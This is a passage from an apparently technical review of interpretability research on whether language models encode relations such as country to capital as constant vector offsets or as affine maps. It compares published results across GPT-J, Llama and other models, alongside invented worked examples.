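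The comparison should also include a constant output. In the four models of Lu and colleagues, always giving a relation's most common answer scored 0.20 on average, against 0.53 to 0.56 for the affine map. For a one-to-one relation, this baseline is too easy to beat because a constant can be right at most once, so R² is the more demanding test. Small samples also make accuracy hard to compare. After setting eight countries aside, Hernandez and colleagues had 16 left whose capitals GPT-J knew, so each country changes accuracy by about six percentage points. Listing the countries on which the translation and the affine map disagree is more informative than comparing two percentages.

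**A causal edit.** The third score tests whether the model responds to changes in s as the map predicts. To make GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, Hernandez and colleagues take the object vector o' of a guitarist and add

Δs = W⁻¹(o' − o)

to the vector for Miles Davis, using an approximate inverse. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the top token. For a translation W is I, so Δs is simply o' − o. If the offset is constant, this equals s' − s, and the edit turns one subject vector into the other. Replacing s with s' outright therefore gives a natural upper limit, and Hernandez and colleagues report this as well.

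Editing is an easier test to pass than faithfulness. In GPT-J, edits succeeded 81% of the time on average, although faithfulness never averaged more than 59%. This may be partly because the edits were larger than the map implies. A map with slope βW implies an edit of W⁻¹(o' − o)/β, but Hernandez and colleagues left out the division by β because larger edits worked better. The success rate is therefore much better evidence for the direction of the edit than for its length.

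The definition of success also varies. Chanin and colleagues only require the new object to become more probable than the old one, even if a third token is more probable than either. They also edit the subject's vector at all layers at once, so that attention cannot pick up the original subject from an unedited layer. A fair comparison uses the same success criterion and editing method for both maps, including the same freedom to scale the edit.

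The last score, ρ, measures W − I on subject differences and is computed from the rescaled Jacobian β*W. It should be reported alongside the scatter of the measured offsets, Σ ‖(o − s) − v‖² / Σ ‖o − ō‖², which is 1 − R² for the translation. If both are small, the offset is close to constant. If ρ is small but the scatter is large, the offsets vary in a way that W does not capture. If ρ is large but the scatter is small, the estimate of W is probably wrong, since the offsets are measured directly from the model. A W fitted by regression on few pairs is unsuitable for this comparison because, when a new subject differs from the training subjects in a new direction, the regression penalty alone determines what W does in that direction.

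### An invented example, from pairs to verdict

This example keeps the two invented countries and adds more invented data. We fit both maps on four countries at (6, 2), (2, 2), (4, 3) and (4, 1), whose capitals are at (7, 6), (3, 6), (5, 6.5) and (5, 5.5), respectively. We hold out three other countries at (8, 3), (0, 1) and (4, 4), whose capitals are at (9, 7), (1, 5) and (5, 7).

The training means are s̄ = (4, 2) and ō = (5, 6), so v = (1, 4). With two coordinates, three suitable pairs are enough to determine an affine map, and here the map with W = diag(1, 0.5) and b = (1, 5) fits all four pairs. The best scaled translation has c = 0.9.

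Suppose the averaged Jacobian is diag(0.25, 0.125). Without rescaling, ρ is 11.4 over the training countries, which suggests that a translation would work very poorly. Multiplying the Jacobian by β* = 4 gives diag(1, 0.5) and lowers ρ to 0.06.

The next table shows scores for all the maps, and for the mistaken version s + b, on the three held-out countries. The score is how often the prediction lies closer to the correct capital than to the other six, and it takes the place of decoding.

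| Map | Total squared error | R² | Right capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 44 | −0.26 | 1 of 3 |
| Constant output | 35 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| s + b | 6 | 0.83 | 3 of 3 |
| Translation | 1 | 0.97 | 3 of 3 |
| Scaled translation | 0.98 | 0.97 | 3 of 3 |
| Affine | 0.5 | 0.99 | 3 of 3 |

The last four maps all give the correct capital for every country, so they have the same faithfulness. The R² of s + b is clearly lower than that of the translation. The affine map has a slightly higher R² than the translation, but only because of the third held-out country, where the affine map is exact and the translation misses by 1. For the first two, the translation is exact and the affine map misses each by 0.5.

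The causal edit aims to change the first held-out country's capital to the second's. The difference between the capitals is (−8, −2). Under the translation, we add this difference to the first country's vector, (8, 3), and get (0, 1), which is exactly the second country's vector. Under the affine map, we instead add W⁻¹(−8, −2) = (−8, −4) and get (0, −1), which does not match the second country's vector.

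A constant offset is good enough for these countries. It misses 3% of the object variance and never changes the answer. Data from the four training countries suggest that W halves the second coordinate, but data from the first two held-out countries suggest otherwise. Settling this would take more countries that differ in that coordinate.

### Results that mislead

A relation with few distinct objects can make almost any map look good. In the data of Rohweder and colleagues, each continent is the answer for 189 landmarks on average, and the affine map reached a faithfulness of 0.92. The warning sign is a constant output, or the most common answer, that scores nearly as well as the map. Valer and colleagues propose a collapse score that detects the problem before any fitting. It is

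1 − H(average of the model's answer probabilities) + average of H(answer probabilities for each subject),

where H is the entropy, scaled to run from 0 (certainty) to 1 (all answers equally likely). The score is near 1 when the model gives almost the same probabilities whatever the subject. It was 0.91 when they asked Gemma-2-2B whether sentences were subjective.

Objects that share a first token also make a map look more faithful than it is, because the usual scoring checks only that token. Rohweder and colleagues at first found a faithfulness of 1.000 for the birth years and election years of presidents. OLMo-3-7B's tokenizer splits off the space before a number, so the model and the map had both predicted only a space. Once the prompt ended with the space, the scores fell to 0.74 and 0.79. In the same study, the model answered "University" for 54 of 91 people when asked where they had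 studied.

Comparing the number of distinct first tokens with the number of distinct objects shows whether objects share first tokens. In GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues found only 380 distinct first tokens among the names of 962 mothers, and Xia and Kalita found seven for all the words formed with "un-". Scoring complete answers is the surest remedy. Chanin and colleagues instead change the estimate by taking the Jacobian of the average over all the object's tokens.

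Sometimes a map returns the subject instead of the answer. Rohweder and colleagues found that their affine map returned "Kazakhstan", "Tanzania" and "Vietnam" instead of those countries' capitals. A translation will do the same if v is too short to outweigh the country's own name. The tester should count these echoes separately, since a different scale might fix them. Echoes are a bigger problem when they are scored as correct. Mexico City and Guatemala City begin with the name of the country, so a first-token score counts a map as correct even if it only returns the subject. If the identity map scores well above zero, such pairs are probably the cause, and the tester should remove them.

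Choosing the best layer separately for each map, as Xia and Kalita did over layers 3 to 9, inflates the scores. If a map's true faithfulness were 0.5 at all seven layers, the test had 16 subjects, and the layers' errors were independent, the best layer would score about 0.67 on average. Neighbouring layers tend to err on the same subjects, so the actual inflation is smaller, but it is largest for the map whose scores fluctuate most. Using a single layer is no better if it was chosen using only one of the maps. Hernandez and colleagues picked each relation's layer by how well edits with W worked there, which puts a translation at a disadvantage if its best layer is a different one. The tester can report every map's score at every layer, or choose each map's layer on the second group of subjects and report the score on the third.

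Finally, the rank used for editing is not the rank of W, so W could still be close to the identity even when this number is low. When Hernandez and colleagues inverted W to make edits, they kept only its strongest directions, from 17 for name to gender up to 243 for antonyms, out of 4,096 in GPT-J. For capitals they kept 68, the number that made the edits work best. Keeping more than about 256 made edits worse, while faithfulness stayed about the same. Chanin and colleagues used 192 for every relation. Even if W had rank 68, it could leave the differences between 24 countries unchanged, since these span at most 23 dimensions.

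## What comparisons in language models have found

Many researchers have fitted affine maps to relations in language models, but few have also fitted a constant offset to the same relations. Those who fitted both in a pretrained model usually found that the affine map predicted the answers better. The gap depends on the relation and on the layers and positions from which the two vectors are taken. It also depends on how many different answers the relation has, since a map can score well on a relation with few answers by always predicting the same answer.

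### Forty-seven relations in three models

Hernandez and colleagues made the broadest comparison, on 47 relations in GPT-J (6 billion parameters), GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) and LLaMA-13B. They used the cross-position design throughout. In GPT-J, they read s between the embedding and layer 11, depending on the relation, and o after the last of the 28 layers, so each map had to replace more than half of the model's layers.

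The affine map was compared with four alternatives. The first, the identity, decodes s unchanged. The second, a translation, adds v to s, where v is the mean of o − s over eight examples. The third is a linear regression of o on s, also fitted to eight examples. The fourth is an affine map that starts from the subject's embedding, before any layer has added information to it.

In GPT-J, the affine map was the most faithful of the five in every category of relation. Hernandez and colleagues describe the identity and translation scores as low, and conclude that a good approximation needs both W and b. The table gives the affine map's faithfulness for the 46 relations they scored individually in GPT-J.

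| Category | Relations | Mean | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 26 | 0.48 | Country to largest city, 0.92 | Company to CEO, 0.06 |
| Commonsense | 8 | 0.64 | Substance to phase of matter, 0.87 | Task to tool, 0.29 |
| Linguistic | 6 | 0.78 | Adjective to comparative, 0.98 | Word to last letter, 0.57 |
| Social bias | 6 | 0.83 | Occupation to gender, 0.98 | Occupation to age, 0.68 |

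"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" charts the translation's results only as an average for each category. The translation could have worked well for two or three of the 26 factual relations without raising their average by much. It did not work well for company to CEO, where no method exceeded 6%, although GPT-J named the right CEO for 69 companies. When every simple map fails, the translation's failure is not evidence that W differs from the identity.

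The relations ranked similarly by affine score in all three models. The rank correlation with GPT-J was 0.85 for GPT-2 XL and 0.71 for LLaMA-13B. Whether a faithful affine map exists therefore seems to depend partly on the relation and not only on the model.

A shortage of examples may well explain why the regression did worse in the comparison. It does not explain why the translation did badly, since averaging over only eight pairs reduces the translation's accuracy only slightly.

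The comparison favoured the affine map in one respect, because Hernandez and colleagues multiplied W by the tuned factor β but did not scale s in the translation s + v. Vectors in the last layer tend to be longer than those in layer 3, so a scaled translation cs + v might have done considerably better.

### Dropping the vector instead of the matrix

Xia and Kalita ran a similar test on the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 40 lists of 50 word pairs. They scored 38 of the lists in GPT-J, again reading s at the subject and o at the prediction. Besides the affine map, they tested W alone and two additive maps, s + b and s + v.

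On 14 morphological relations, such as noun to plural, W alone was 90% faithful and the affine map 95%. On the non-morphological relations, which cover general knowledge and word meaning, W alone was 40% faithful and the affine map 61%. Results for Llama-7b were similar.

Xia and Kalita got the 90% by keeping W and dropping the vector b, whereas a translation keeps b and replaces W with the identity. Their result therefore doesn't support a simpler, offset-like map. With b = 0, the offset for a word is (W − I)s, which is the same for every word only if W preserves the differences between words. W alone could reach 90% whether or not it preserves them.

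In a separate result, neither of the two additive maps could reproduce morphology, which is evidence against a constant offset. In a shorter paper, *Linear Decoding of Morphology Relations in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) call W sufficient for most morphological relations, because it does well alone, and necessary, because faithfulness drops when the identity replaces it. They suggest that W produces the different forms of a word, while b moves from one concept to another.

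The choice of β narrows the gap between 90% and 95%. β has no effect on W alone, because Ws and 7Ws decode to the same token. In the affine map, a β of 7 gives W seven times its estimated weight relative to b. This brings the affine map closer to W alone, so the two maps were likely to agree on many words.

Nor does a faithful first token always mean that W has produced the right word. Xia and Kalita sorted the top predictions of W alone for three relations:

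| Relation | Full form | Stem only | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun to plural | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Verb to noun in -tion | 23 | 11 | 9 |
| Adjective to noun in -ness | 7 | 35 | 6 |

For plurals, W does more than copy the noun, since it also turns "child" into "children" and "woman" into "women". For nouns in -ness, it mostly returns the stem, which can be counted as correct under the usual score because the stem is the answer's first token. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related effect, in which a matrix fitted to the relation between a word and its first letter also worked for superlatives. This is probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

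The translation may fail on plurals because of the distance between the layers rather than anything specific to plurals, though Xia and Kalita do not test this explanation. The 50 plurals on the list begin with 47 different tokens, so a successful map has to preserve which noun it started from. The middle layers hold this information, but apparently not in a form that the final decoding step can read, since the identity map also scores badly. A matrix can change that form, but a translation cannot. If this explanation is right, a translation might succeed on the same nouns when both vectors come from late layers at the last position.

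### Relations with few answers

The additive maps did much better on meaning and general knowledge, especially where the affine map was far ahead of W alone. The clearest example comes from Llama-7b. For the relation from a thing to its colour, W alone was 19% faithful, s + b 45% and the affine map 70%, and Xia and Kalita conclude that this map is mainly additive. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, W alone reached 56% and the affine map 68%.

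But there are few common colours, so a constant output could also score 45%. If b is much longer than s, then s + b points in nearly the same direction for every subject and decodes to the same colour. Xia and Kalita's projections suggest this, since b accounted for most of the movement between subject and object vectors. Ruling out a constant output would require scoring b alone, or a rule that always names the most common colour, and they report neither score.

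They do report how many different first tokens the correct answers have in some of the English lists. That number limits how high a constant output could score. If 50 answers begin with k different tokens, the most common token can begin at most 50 − (k − 1) of them.

| Relation | Different first tokens | Highest possible score for a constant output |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective to adjective with over- | 4 | 94% |
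| Adjective to adjective with un- | 7 | 88% |
| Name to nationality | 13 | 76% |
| Animal to shelter | 18 | 66% |
| Word to more intense synonym | 35 | 32% |
| Noun to plural | 47 | 8% |

A high score for an additive map would be good evidence that the map uses the subject if the score were on the synonyms, but not if it were on nationalities.

The additive maps may do well on meaning and badly on morphology partly because the morphological relations have more distinct answers. The relations that add a prefix support this explanation. They are morphological, yet they were among the exceptions in which adding b to Ws helped a lot. When almost every answer begins with "un", b can supply that token regardless of the adjective.

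A constant output sometimes does better than a trained affine map. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators* compares trained affine maps with a rule that always gives a relation's most common object. On held-out pairs from the 47 relations of Hernandez and colleagues, the affine maps matched or beat the rule on 34 relations and lost on 13. On a larger set of 79 relations, they won on 49, tied on 8 and lost on 22, with an average score of 0.42 against the rule's 0.30. An offset that beats W alone on one of these relations may therefore still do no better than always giving the most common object.

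### A constant vector in place of solved examples

Language models usually perform a task better when the prompt begins with solved examples. Researchers use task vectors to get the same improvement by changing the model's activations instead of adding examples. In *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) tested whether one constant vector can do this.

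One comparison used Llama-3.1-8B and eight classification tasks, such as naming the topic of a news article or the sentiment of a film review. The vector s comes from the last position and last layer when the prompt contains only the text to classify. The vector o comes from the same position and layer when 30 solved examples precede the text. This is a two-context design, although both prompts end in the same words.

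Kwon and colleagues used 256 texts to estimate three maps from s to o. The first adds the mean of o − s. The second predicts o − s as the product As, where the matrix A comes from ridge regression. The third predicts o − s with a small neural network. The ridge penalty pulls the whole map, I + A, towards the identity, so it does not bias the test against a constant offset.

| Method | Average accuracy |
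|---|---|
| No examples, s unchanged | 63.48% |
| Constant vector | 55.72% |
| Linear map | 75.21% |
| Two-layer network | 77.74% |
| Solved examples in the prompt | 82.66% |

These figures measure agreement with the correct labels, not faithfulness. But Kwon and colleagues also measured how far each method's label probabilities were from those the model gives with the examples. The distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) was 0.694 for the constant vector and 0.147 for the linear map, so the linear map also imitates the model much better.

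The constant vector did worse than no vector at all. Part of the reason is that Kwon and colleagues add it after the last layer. As they describe the model, the score of a label is then the inner product of the vector with that label's output direction u:

u·(s + v) = u·s + u·v.

The term u·v is the same for every text, so a constant vector only moves the threshold between the labels. It can make the model more inclined to answer "positive" in general without making it better at telling positive reviews from negative ones.

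The same vector might do better if added at an earlier layer, because the later layers would process it together with the text. On the same model and tasks, Kwon and colleagues added the function vectors of Todd and colleagues at an intermediate layer and got 66.75%, slightly better than leaving s unchanged.

The mean offset may also be the wrong constant. If the examples mainly exaggerate the differences between texts, so that o = cs + b with c greater than 1, the vector to add is b/c, which generally differs from the mean offset. Kwon and colleagues did not test a scaled translation, or any constant vector other than the mean offset, at the last layer alone. Their result is strong evidence against the mean offset there, but weaker evidence against constant vectors in general.

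The tasks also differ from relations such as country to capital. They have between 2 and 14 possible labels, and s and o represent the same text with and without examples rather than two different things.

### Newer estimates without an offset baseline

Three recent studies compare ways of estimating a linear or affine map but do not include a constant offset in the comparison. They cast doubt on the averaged Jacobian, which supplied W in the comparisons by Hernandez and colleagues and by Xia and Kalita.

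Valer and colleagues compared their trained probe with the Jacobian map on four properties of sentences (language, tense, subjectivity and truth) in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The Jacobian map came close to the probe in both models only for truth. Computing the Jacobian took about 30 minutes for one layer of one relation, while training and testing the probe on every layer took 40 minutes.

In two cases, the Jacobian map matched the model's answers far better than the correct ones. The model's answers in those cases were heavily skewed towards a few tokens: "False" for subjectivity in Llama, and "Arabic" and "Swahili" for language in Gemma. The map may therefore have matched them more because they were repetitive than because it used the sentence. Valer and colleagues' only baseline was a probe trained on shuffled vectors. This shows that the sentence vectors contain the property, but not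 whether a constant offset could extract it.

*TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) replaces the Jacobian with a different matrix. It fixes the attention weights and normalization factors at the values the model computes for a given prompt, and replaces each neuron's activation function φ(z) with multiplication by the fixed number φ(z)/z. The whole transformer then becomes a linear operator that reproduces the model's output on that prompt.

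This operator generally differs from the Jacobian. For the function z² at z = 3, the Jacobian is the slope, 6, while the fixed ratio is 9/3 = 3. Atad and colleagues compared the two in Pythia-1B, averaging over three examples per relation. The operator gave the model's top token more often than the Jacobian map on most of the relations they examined. For occupation to age, both were close to random guessing. The Jacobian map might have done better with more examples, since the scores of Hernandez and colleagues levelled off at about five.

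A better prediction does not make this operator a better test for W = I. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 for every country, adding the same vector to each. Its Jacobian is zero, so the Jacobian method correctly puts its contribution in b. This operator uses the fixed ratio 1/z instead, so it puts the contribution in the matrix. It could therefore produce a matrix far from the identity even for a relation with a constant offset.

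*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators* trains affine maps to predict the correct objects instead of deriving the maps from the model's Jacobian. One set of fewer than a million shared parameters generates the matrices for all 47 relations. The trained maps were more faithful than 47 separate Jacobian matrices, which had 788 million entries in total and an average faithfulness of 0.41. However, the trained maps had the advantage of learning from many more pairs than the eight used for each Jacobian.

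The researchers then applied the matrix of one relation to the subjects of another. Matrices for the gender associated with an occupation, a personal characteristic or a university degree were largely interchangeable, with a faithfulness of about 0.65. They conclude that such a matrix extracts a general property, such as gender or country, and does not encode one specific relation. A matrix that extracts gender has to discard most other differences between occupations instead of preserving them. However, these relations have only two possible answers, so 0.65 is not far above chance.

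They also found a group of relations they call "identity", such as a chip and its manufacturer or a theorem and the mathematician it is named after. In these cases, the matrix W only has to pass on something like a name that the subject already contains. Because the identity is between words rather than vectors, W can turn a middle-layer vector for a name into a last-layer vector for the same name and still be far from the identity matrix I.

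The researchers used 50 arithmetic relations, such as "plus 6" and "minus 13", and trained the shared parameters on three quarters of them. For the relations they had left out, the resulting matrices gave the right number 96% of the time on average. The researchers did not test a constant offset, although arithmetic would have been a natural place to do so. If numbers lay at equal intervals along a line in the model, one vector per relation would be enough.

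### Two accounts of the past tense

Findings seem to conflict on whether the past tense is a constant offset. Merullo and colleagues found that one stored vector moves many verbs towards their past tense in GPT-2 Medium. In GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 0.95 for the affine map on the past tense, but Xia and Kalita found that additive maps fail on morphology.

The two accounts can both be true because they concern different subject vectors. Merullo and colleagues added their vector at the last position, after the model had moved the verb there. The other two groups read s at the verb itself. Suppose attention moves the verb to the last position by multiplying s by a matrix A, and a later layer adds the same vector v for every verb. Then

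o = As + v.

At the last position, the vector changes from As to As + v, a constant offset. Between the two positions, the map is affine, with W = A and b = v, so adding v to s fails unless A preserves the differences between verbs.

One finding seems to contradict this. If b = v supplied the past tense, W alone should return "walk" and not "walked", yet W alone does well on morphology. But W can also supply v. Suppose all verbs share a component, so that some vector m has mᵀs = 1 for every verb. Then

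(A + vmᵀ)s = As + v,

and the matrix in brackets adds the past tense without any b. Ethayarajh's matrix, which replaced a translation in word embeddings, works in much the same way. Since m cancels when one verb's vector is subtracted from another's, it does not affect a test based on subject differences.

This makes the findings compatible but doesn't show that the model works this way. The direct evidence for the additive step is modest. The stored vector rarely made the past tense the top token in GPT-2 Medium, and its effect was weaker still in GPT-J, where the 0.95 was measured. To settle the question, someone would have to fit both a translation and an affine map to the same verbs at GPT-J's last position, before and after the past tense appears, which none of these studies did.

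### The results side by side

The scores in this table can be compared within a row but not between rows, partly because both Kwon and colleagues and *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators* count correct answers rather than matches with the model's own top token.

| Study and model | Relations | From s to o | Constant offset | Other simple baseline | Linear or affine map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
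| Hernandez and colleagues, GPT-J | 47 of four kinds | Subject to prediction | Below affine in every category | Constant output: 0.17 | Affine: 0.59 |
| Xia and Kalita, GPT-J | 14 morphological | Subject to prediction | Fails | None | W alone: 90%; affine: 95% |
| Xia and Kalita, GPT-J | Non-morphological | Subject to prediction | Does well on many | None | W alone: 40%; affine: 61% |
| Xia and Kalita, Llama-7b | Thing to colour | Subject to prediction | s + b: 45% | None | W alone: 19%; affine: 70% |
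| Kwon and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 8 classification tasks | Without examples to with examples | 55.72% | s unchanged: 63.48% | Linear: 75.21% |
| *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators*, GPT-J | 79 of various kinds | Subject to prediction | Not tested | Most common object: 0.30 | Trained affine: 0.42 |
| Valer and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B | 4 properties of sentences | Sentence to answer probabilities | Not tested | Shuffled vectors | Probe above Jacobian map on most |
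| Atad and colleagues, Pythia-1B | Several kinds | Subject to prediction | Not tested | Random guess | Fixed operator above Jacobian map on most |

### How many relations could have a constant offset

None of these studies counts the relations on which a translation matches the affine map, but the scores and lists from Hernandez and colleagues can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on that number for GPT-J.

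An exact offset needs a relation in which subjects rarely share an object. By the threshold of Sun and colleagues, fewer than 1.5 subjects per object on average, 21 of the 46 relations qualify. There must also be a reasonably faithful affine map to begin with. If we require a faithfulness above 0.6, only eight of the 21 remain:

- adjective to comparative (0.98)
- verb to past tense (0.95)
- adjective to superlative (0.93)
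- country to largest city (0.92)
- country to capital (0.88)
- adjective to antonym (0.69)
- singer to band (0.64)
- person to university (0.64)

These eight relations are 17% of the 46, and several are doubtful. The first three are morphological, and Xia and Kalita's additive maps failed on morphology, although they did not test comparatives. Antonyms need object vectors that differ in the opposite direction from the subject vectors. The 69 universities have only 37 different first tokens, which inflates the affine score. The strongest candidates are capitals, largest cities and bands. For each of these, Hernandez and colleagues had at most 16 subjects that GPT-J answered correctly, after setting aside the examples.

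The limit applies to exact offsets between the subject and the prediction. An inexact offset can still give the right token for a relation outside the list, and a relation can have a constant offset at the last position without having one between positions. The limit also depends on the Jacobian method finding a good affine map wherever one exists, and the results of Valer and colleagues cast doubt on this. In small transformers trained on invented families, Kim and colleagues found that an offset worked for two of eight relations.

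None of these studies compared an offset with an affine map in a model larger than LLaMA-13B. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators* includes GPT-NeoX-20B, and Kwon and colleagues applied their linear map to a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, but neither tested a constant offset in those models. None of the comparisons used frontier models or mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward networks. All of the comparisons used the whole residual stream vector, so they could have missed an offset that is constant in some directions but not in others.

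## Looking for the offset in a subspace

A language model's vector for "France" encodes facts about France along with details such as how the word is spelled. If the offsets from countries to capitals disagree only in such details, a test on full activation vectors fails even though the offsets agree in every direction related to meaning. So if an offset fails on full activations, a tester can discard some directions and try again.

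Let L be a matrix, applied to subject and object vectors alike. The offset becomes

Lo − Ls = L(W − I)s + Lb,

and the offsets of two subjects s and s' differ by

L(W − I)(s − s').

After applying L, the offset is constant if and only if L(W − I)(s − s') is zero for every pair of subjects. On full vectors, (W − I)(s − s') itself had to be zero. Now L only has to send it to zero, so W can change the subject differences in any way along the directions that L discards, and the relation need not even be affine there. The shared offset is Lv, where v is again the mean of o − s.

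An invertible L sends only the zero vector to zero, so it cannot turn a varying offset into an exactly constant one. It can still shrink the differences between offsets, which may be enough to pick out the right object.

### Two meaning coordinates and one spelling coordinate

Suppose the first two coordinates of a vector describe meaning and the third describes spelling. W keeps the first two coordinates unchanged and reverses the sign of the third, and b is (1, 1, 0).

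| | Country | Capital | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0, 3) | (1, 1, −3) | (1, 1, −6) |
| B | (2, 0, −3) | (3, 1, 3) | (1, 1, 6) |
| C | (0, 2, 0) | (1, 3, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

The mean offset is (1, 1, 0). Adding it to country A gives (1, 1, 3), which is 6 away from A's capital but 2 away from B's. Adding it to country B likewise gives a point nearest to A's capital, so the translation picks the right capital only for C. For these full vectors, ρ, the share of object variance that a translation misses, is 3.1.

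With L = diag(1, 1, 0), which discards spelling, every offset is (1, 1) and all three countries map exactly to their capitals. The invertible L = diag(1, 1, 0.1) also gives the correct capital for all three. The offsets still differ slightly in the third coordinate, but ρ falls to 0.13.

### An L that erases the subjects

L = 0 satisfies the condition for any relation, because every offset becomes zero. A less obvious failure is an L that keeps only a direction separating countries from capitals, which maps all countries to one point and all capitals to another. The offset is then constant and nonzero, but adding it to France gives a point that Paris and Tokyo share. L can also merge only some of the capitals. If it keeps only the first coordinate in the example, every offset is exactly 1, but the capitals of A and C coincide.

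The remedy is to require that Ls + Lv lie closer to the right object than to any other candidate. An L that merges all the capitals does no better than chance, and one that keeps only the continent can't distinguish between capitals on the same continent. The candidates should also include the countries. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) recount in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* that the computed vector in word analogies often lies closest to one of the input words, and the expected answer appears only because the test excludes those words.

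Lin, Liu and colleagues built this requirement into the training of TransR, a knowledge-graph method introduced in *Learning Entity and Relation Embeddings for Knowledge Graph Completion*. TransR gives each relation a matrix, which projects both subject and object, and a vector, which translates between the projections. Training penalizes the model unless a true fact fits better than a corrupted one, such as France paired with Tokyo, by a set margin. A matrix that mapped every entity to zero would make both fit equally well, so the penalty would equal the margin.

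On one-to-one relations in Freebase, TransR ranked the right object in the top ten 79.2% of the time, compared with 43.7% for TransE, which translates without projecting. On many-to-one relations, TransR scored 90.4% and TransE 66.7%. Better training may account for some of these gaps, since TransE beat both many-to-one scores in later tests by Sun and colleagues.

Picking out the right object doesn't prove that the offset is constant. France may already lie closer to Paris than to other capitals, so adding any vector that points roughly from the countries towards the capitals would give a result nearest to Paris. *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) found that in word2vec embeddings, the similarity between the two words of a pair contributed more to analogy scores than the similarity between offsets did.

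They therefore compared the true offsets with offsets from shuffled pairs, such as France to Beijing. Shuffling changes the individual offsets but not their mean. Their pairing consistency score is the chance that two true offsets are more alike in direction than two shuffled ones. It is 0.5 if countries and capitals merely form two clusters, and 1 if the true offsets are always more alike. Several standard word embeddings showed pairing consistency. The score works equally well on the projected vectors Ls and Lo.

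### Subspaces from attention heads

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, took their L from the weights of Llama-2-7b. The learned matrix of an attention head is the product OV of an output matrix and a value matrix, and it determines what the head can extract from a vector. They added up these products for 80 of the model's 1,024 heads:

L = Σ OV.

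One version of L uses concept heads, which copy word meanings, and another uses token heads, which copy exact tokens. The 80 heads come from different layers, but L applies them all to vectors from a single layer. This works only if those layers represent the same content along similar directions.

The test is a two-context design. The researchers ran the model on each word separately, after a fixed phrase such as "She travelled to", and read the vector at the word's last token. The phrase is the same for Greece and Athens, so it adds no difference in wording to the offset. For every two pairs in a relation they then computed, for example,

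L(Athens) − L(Greece) + L(China)

and checked whether L(Beijing) was the nearest of all the words in the task. The offset comes from one pair instead of an average, so noise in that pair counts in full. The operands stayed among the candidates, and in some tasks they were frequent wrong answers. On the other hand, the search covered only the task's own words and not the whole vocabulary.

Accuracy rose from 47% on raw activation vectors to 80% with the concept heads. For capitals, the arithmetic did as well as the model itself does when it answers after five solved examples. Other relations gained from other heads:

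| Relation | Example | Which heads help |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Greece → Athens | Concept |
| Family word to its female counterpart | uncle → aunt | Concept |
| Noun to plural | cow → cows | Either |
| Verb to third person | search → searches | Token only |
| Verb to present participle | code → coding | Token |
| Adjective to adverb | quick → quickly | Token, but the sum of all heads does no worse |
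| Adjective to comparative or superlative | big → bigger | Neither beats the sum of all heads |
| Adjective to opposite | likely → unlikely | Neither |

Feucht, Wallace and Bau attribute the low score on opposites to the cycle that rules out a constant offset, though a list that gives each pair in only one direction could still have one. Many other tasks also failed. Some are many-to-one, such as finding a word's first letter, where the token heads improved on raw vectors but did not make the arithmetic reliable. Others, such as matching national parks with states, may be too complex for the model to encode in this form.

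Although the token heads helped, accuracy stayed lower on present participles than on capitals. This is puzzling because present participles look simpler. The fixed phrase also affects accuracy for some relations. Removing "You will have to pay in" lowered accuracy on currencies a lot, perhaps because a word like "real" is not recognizable as a currency on its own.

The sum over 80 heads has full rank, so it discards no directions. Like diag(1, 1, 0.1) in the example, it can only weaken some relative to others. The researchers therefore kept the r strongest directions of L and set the rest to zero. Accuracy on the selected tasks held up with r as low as 256 out of 4,096, so the arithmetic works even when L discards 3,840 directions.

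This keeps most of the compactness of a constant offset. A rank-256 projection takes about a million numbers, a sixteenth as many as a full W. All the relations that use the concept heads can share the projection, so each relation needs only 256 numbers of its own.

These accuracies do not measure how constant the projected offsets are. Concept heads might help mainly by bringing China closer to Beijing, so it would be useful to also report a pairing consistency score or the R² of a translation after projection.

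### Regression on principal components

In *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, Lee and Vijayan (2026) looked for subspaces in six models with 6 to 32 billion parameters. For each of six tasks, they wrote 200 prompts, each containing five solved examples and a final question. They collected the residual stream at every token and layer, scaled the vectors to length 1, and extracted 30 principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. These components covered 40% to 90% of the variance.

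They then took one component and one layer at a time. For each of the 1,000 solved examples they read three coordinates along the component: q for the query (France), p for the separator before the answer, and a for the answer (Paris). They fitted

a = αq + βp + γ

and recorded R². The table gives the average of the three best values for each model. Its last column comes from an experiment in which they disturbed the final separator along the three best or the three worst components.

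| Model | R², country to capital | R², antonyms | Capital answers changed: best / worst components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 0.99 | 0.96 | 100% / 25% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.98 | 0.97 | 96% / 8% |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.98 | 0.97 | 99% / 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.94 | Not tested |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 72% / 0% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.89 | 0.86 | Not tested |

Lee and Vijayan shuffled the answers and again picked the three best values. R² was at most 0.02, so picking the best of many components does not explain the high scores.

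However, a high R² is not evidence of a constant offset. A constant offset requires α = 1 and no contribution from the separator, but R² can be 1 for any α and β. The model also predicts the answer at the separator, so the separator's vector may already contain the capital. The regression could then succeed without using the country.

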